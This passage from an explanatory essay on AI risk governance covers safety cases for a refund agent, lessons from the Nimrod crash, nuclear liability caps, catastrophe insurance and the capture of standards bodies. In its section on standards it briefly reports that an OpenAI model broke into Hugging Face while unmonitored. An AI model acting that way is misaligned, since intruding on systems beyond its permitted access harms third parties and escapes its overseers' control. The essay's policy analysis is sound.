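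For the refund agent, the main claim might be that wrong decisions will cost the retailer and its shoppers no more than $60,000 a year. The argument would be that the agent errs in at most 2% of cases and that the clerk's review stops at least 75% of those errors. The evidence would include tests in fluent and poor English and a sample of the clerk's decisions. An auditor could challenge each step, for example by asking whether the clerk still catches 75% of errors in the week before Christmas. A checklist that covered only whether a human reviews doubtful requests would miss a drop in how many errors the clerk catches.

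OpenAI still treated safety cases as an aspiration in September 2026, and warned that each new level of AI capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced them. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. This is an advance on the usual practice of testing a model shortly before launch, because it also covers internal use.

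Safety cases will protect people only if reviewers are willing to reject weak arguments. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had been flying since 1969 when contractors completed a safety case for it in 2005. The following year, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the people who wrote the safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it.

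An AI company that is eager to launch could easily make the same mistake. The best protection would be to pay someone outside the project to look for the flaw in the argument and let that person delay the release.

### Liability and losses larger than the company

Liability makes a company pay the people it harms. The company then bears a larger share of the harm, so, by the earlier formula for safety spending, it is worth spending more to prevent it. Unlike a standard, liability doesn't require anyone to know in advance which precautions will work. The company can look for the cheapest way to avoid harm, including ways that no regulator has thought of.

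Victims first have to prove their case, which is often difficult with AI. If hackers use a model to attack a hospital, the patients may never learn which model it was. Small losses are also unlikely to reach court. The retailer's agent wrongly refused 5,400 requests worth $60 each, and hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $60. Revised EU rules will make some cases easier. From December 9, 2026, they treat software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The rules don't cover purely financial losses such as a missing refund. A separate proposal on AI liability would have helped more victims, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

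Kierans and colleagues also want AI developers to be liable for some misuse. They point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that other people cause if the operator failed to take adequate security measures. This seems fair where a developer skipped a known safeguard, such as screening users for hackers, but it is harder to justify where the attacker could have done the same with any other developer's model.

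Nuclear power also shows where liability stops working. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of each large American reactor buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the total available is

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16 billion

The owners owe nothing beyond that sum, and Congress would have to decide who pays the rest. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, nearly 12 times the American cap. Japanese law set no limit on what the plant's owner had to pay, but the company could not afford the cost, and the government had to take control of the company in 2012. Removing the American cap would therefore not enable a reactor owner to pay for such a disaster.

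The shared contribution is the part of the nuclear system most useful for AI. Because each reactor owner can lose money from another owner's accident, it has another reason to support the industry's inspections of its competitors. If frontier developers had to contribute to a similar fund, Anthropic would have a financial interest in how carefully xAI tests its models.

Kierans and colleagues suggest rewarding developers who obtain federal certification with a cap on liability. Companies would probably accept this, since a cap makes their costs more predictable. But the cap would relieve them of responsibility for the largest disasters, where they already have too little reason to be careful, so it makes sense only if the certification is demanding.

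### When insurance improves safety

Insurance can make a company act as though it could pay for a disaster. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets. If it is careless, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that causes $100 billion of damage, and if it is careful the chance is 1%. Without insurance, the developer can lose only what it owns, so being careful reduces its expected loss by 9% of $20 billion, or $1.8 billion. If the law required it to insure the full $100 billion, an insurer that priced by risk would charge about $10 billion if the developer was careless and $1 billion if it was careful. Being careful would then save the developer $9 billion in premiums, five times as much as without insurance.

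The effect of insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. If both pay the same premium, a developer saves nothing by being careful. It may even take more risks because the insurer will cover its losses, a problem economists call moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, make it pay the first part of any loss, require precautions and fund safety research. But some have priced risks too low to win customers, encouraged superficial compliance, or helped clients avoid liability by hiding information.

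According to the paper, insurance can add the most for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers. Customers already punish companies for faulty products, but companies face no such pressure over a rare disaster before it happens, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident that it won't happen to them.

But this benefit is unlikely without a law. The paper recommends requiring a few leading developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, and warns against a broad requirement to buy a little cover for everything. Preferably, the developers would use a single specialised insurer that they own together. It would not have to cut its prices to keep customers, and each developer would pay for the others' accidents. The law should also stop a developer from setting up its own insurance company, since the risk would then never leave the firm.

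An insurer owned by the developers could also be too lenient with them, especially if it had no competitors. The nuclear industry's inspectors avoided this partly because a federal regulator backed them, and an AI insurer would probably need the same backing. The paper's author works for the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI, but says the company did not fund the research.

Ordinary insurance could still help the software firms and retailers further down the supply chain. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that some owners of commercial buildings installed new roofs when the cost of insuring against natural disasters rose. An insurer could similarly offer a discount to a retailer that caps daily refunds, because the cap limits the loss from any attack.

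Pricing AI risks is difficult, however, partly because thousands of companies rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in an average year, and the chance of paying more than $20 million in any year is less than 1 in 500. But if all the retailers use the same model and one bad update causes all the losses, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The average yearly payout is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the $1 billion loss.

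Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle these requests quickly, because companies can't plan without knowing whether they are covered. If the exclusion were clear, a company would at least know that it needs to reduce the risk or buy special cover.

### Who writes the standards, and how fast they age

Dominant companies often help write their industry's standards, and they can use that role to keep competitors out. In 1980 American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic ones. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the national electrical code and vote at its annual meeting. The meeting rejected plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court later ruled that a company could be liable under antitrust law for such conduct.

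AI standards could go the same way. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would work with other frontier developers on industry-led standards, and it backed a California bill on standards for AI auditors. Developers know things about their models that nobody else knows, so a committee without them would write worse rules. But as with purchasing rules, a standard that requires paperwork favors large companies more than a standard that sets a maximum failure rate. Committees should therefore include people who don't sell AI, and governments may have to pay for their time, because attending years of meetings is expensive.

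The speed of AI development is a more serious objection. ISO/IEC 42001 was only three years old in December 2026, yet Ziosi and colleagues note that standard-setters largely developed it and similar documents before general-purpose AI emerged. Even a company's own rules can become outdated quickly, and an international committee that needs several years to agree on a document would hardly do better. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August that its Preparedness Framework, most of it from December 2023, no longer fitted its systems. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it underestimated what the model could do.

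This is a strong argument against writing detailed technical methods into a formal standard or a law, but a weaker one against requirements that don't depend on the technology, such as reporting incidents within 72 hours or letting outsiders repeat a test. A standard can also set a limit and leave the test to a smaller group that updates it every few months. When a company rewrites its own rules, outsiders need to compare the old and new versions, because a company close to a limit has a reason to loosen it.

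The last objection is that companies will aim for compliance instead of safety. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the years before Fukushima, when nuclear organisations in Japan followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge. Gujarat's factories filed audits for more than a decade without anyone checking whether the numbers were true. In both cases the paperwork may have done harm by giving the impression that somebody was dealing with the danger.

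Regulators can make empty compliance harder by checking results, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they measured the smoke themselves. For AI, regulators could test some products without warning and compare the results with what the company reported. This would work well for a refund agent, which makes thousands of decisions a week. Regulators can't measure results for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they have to judge the company's safeguards and reasoning, where empty compliance is hardest to detect.
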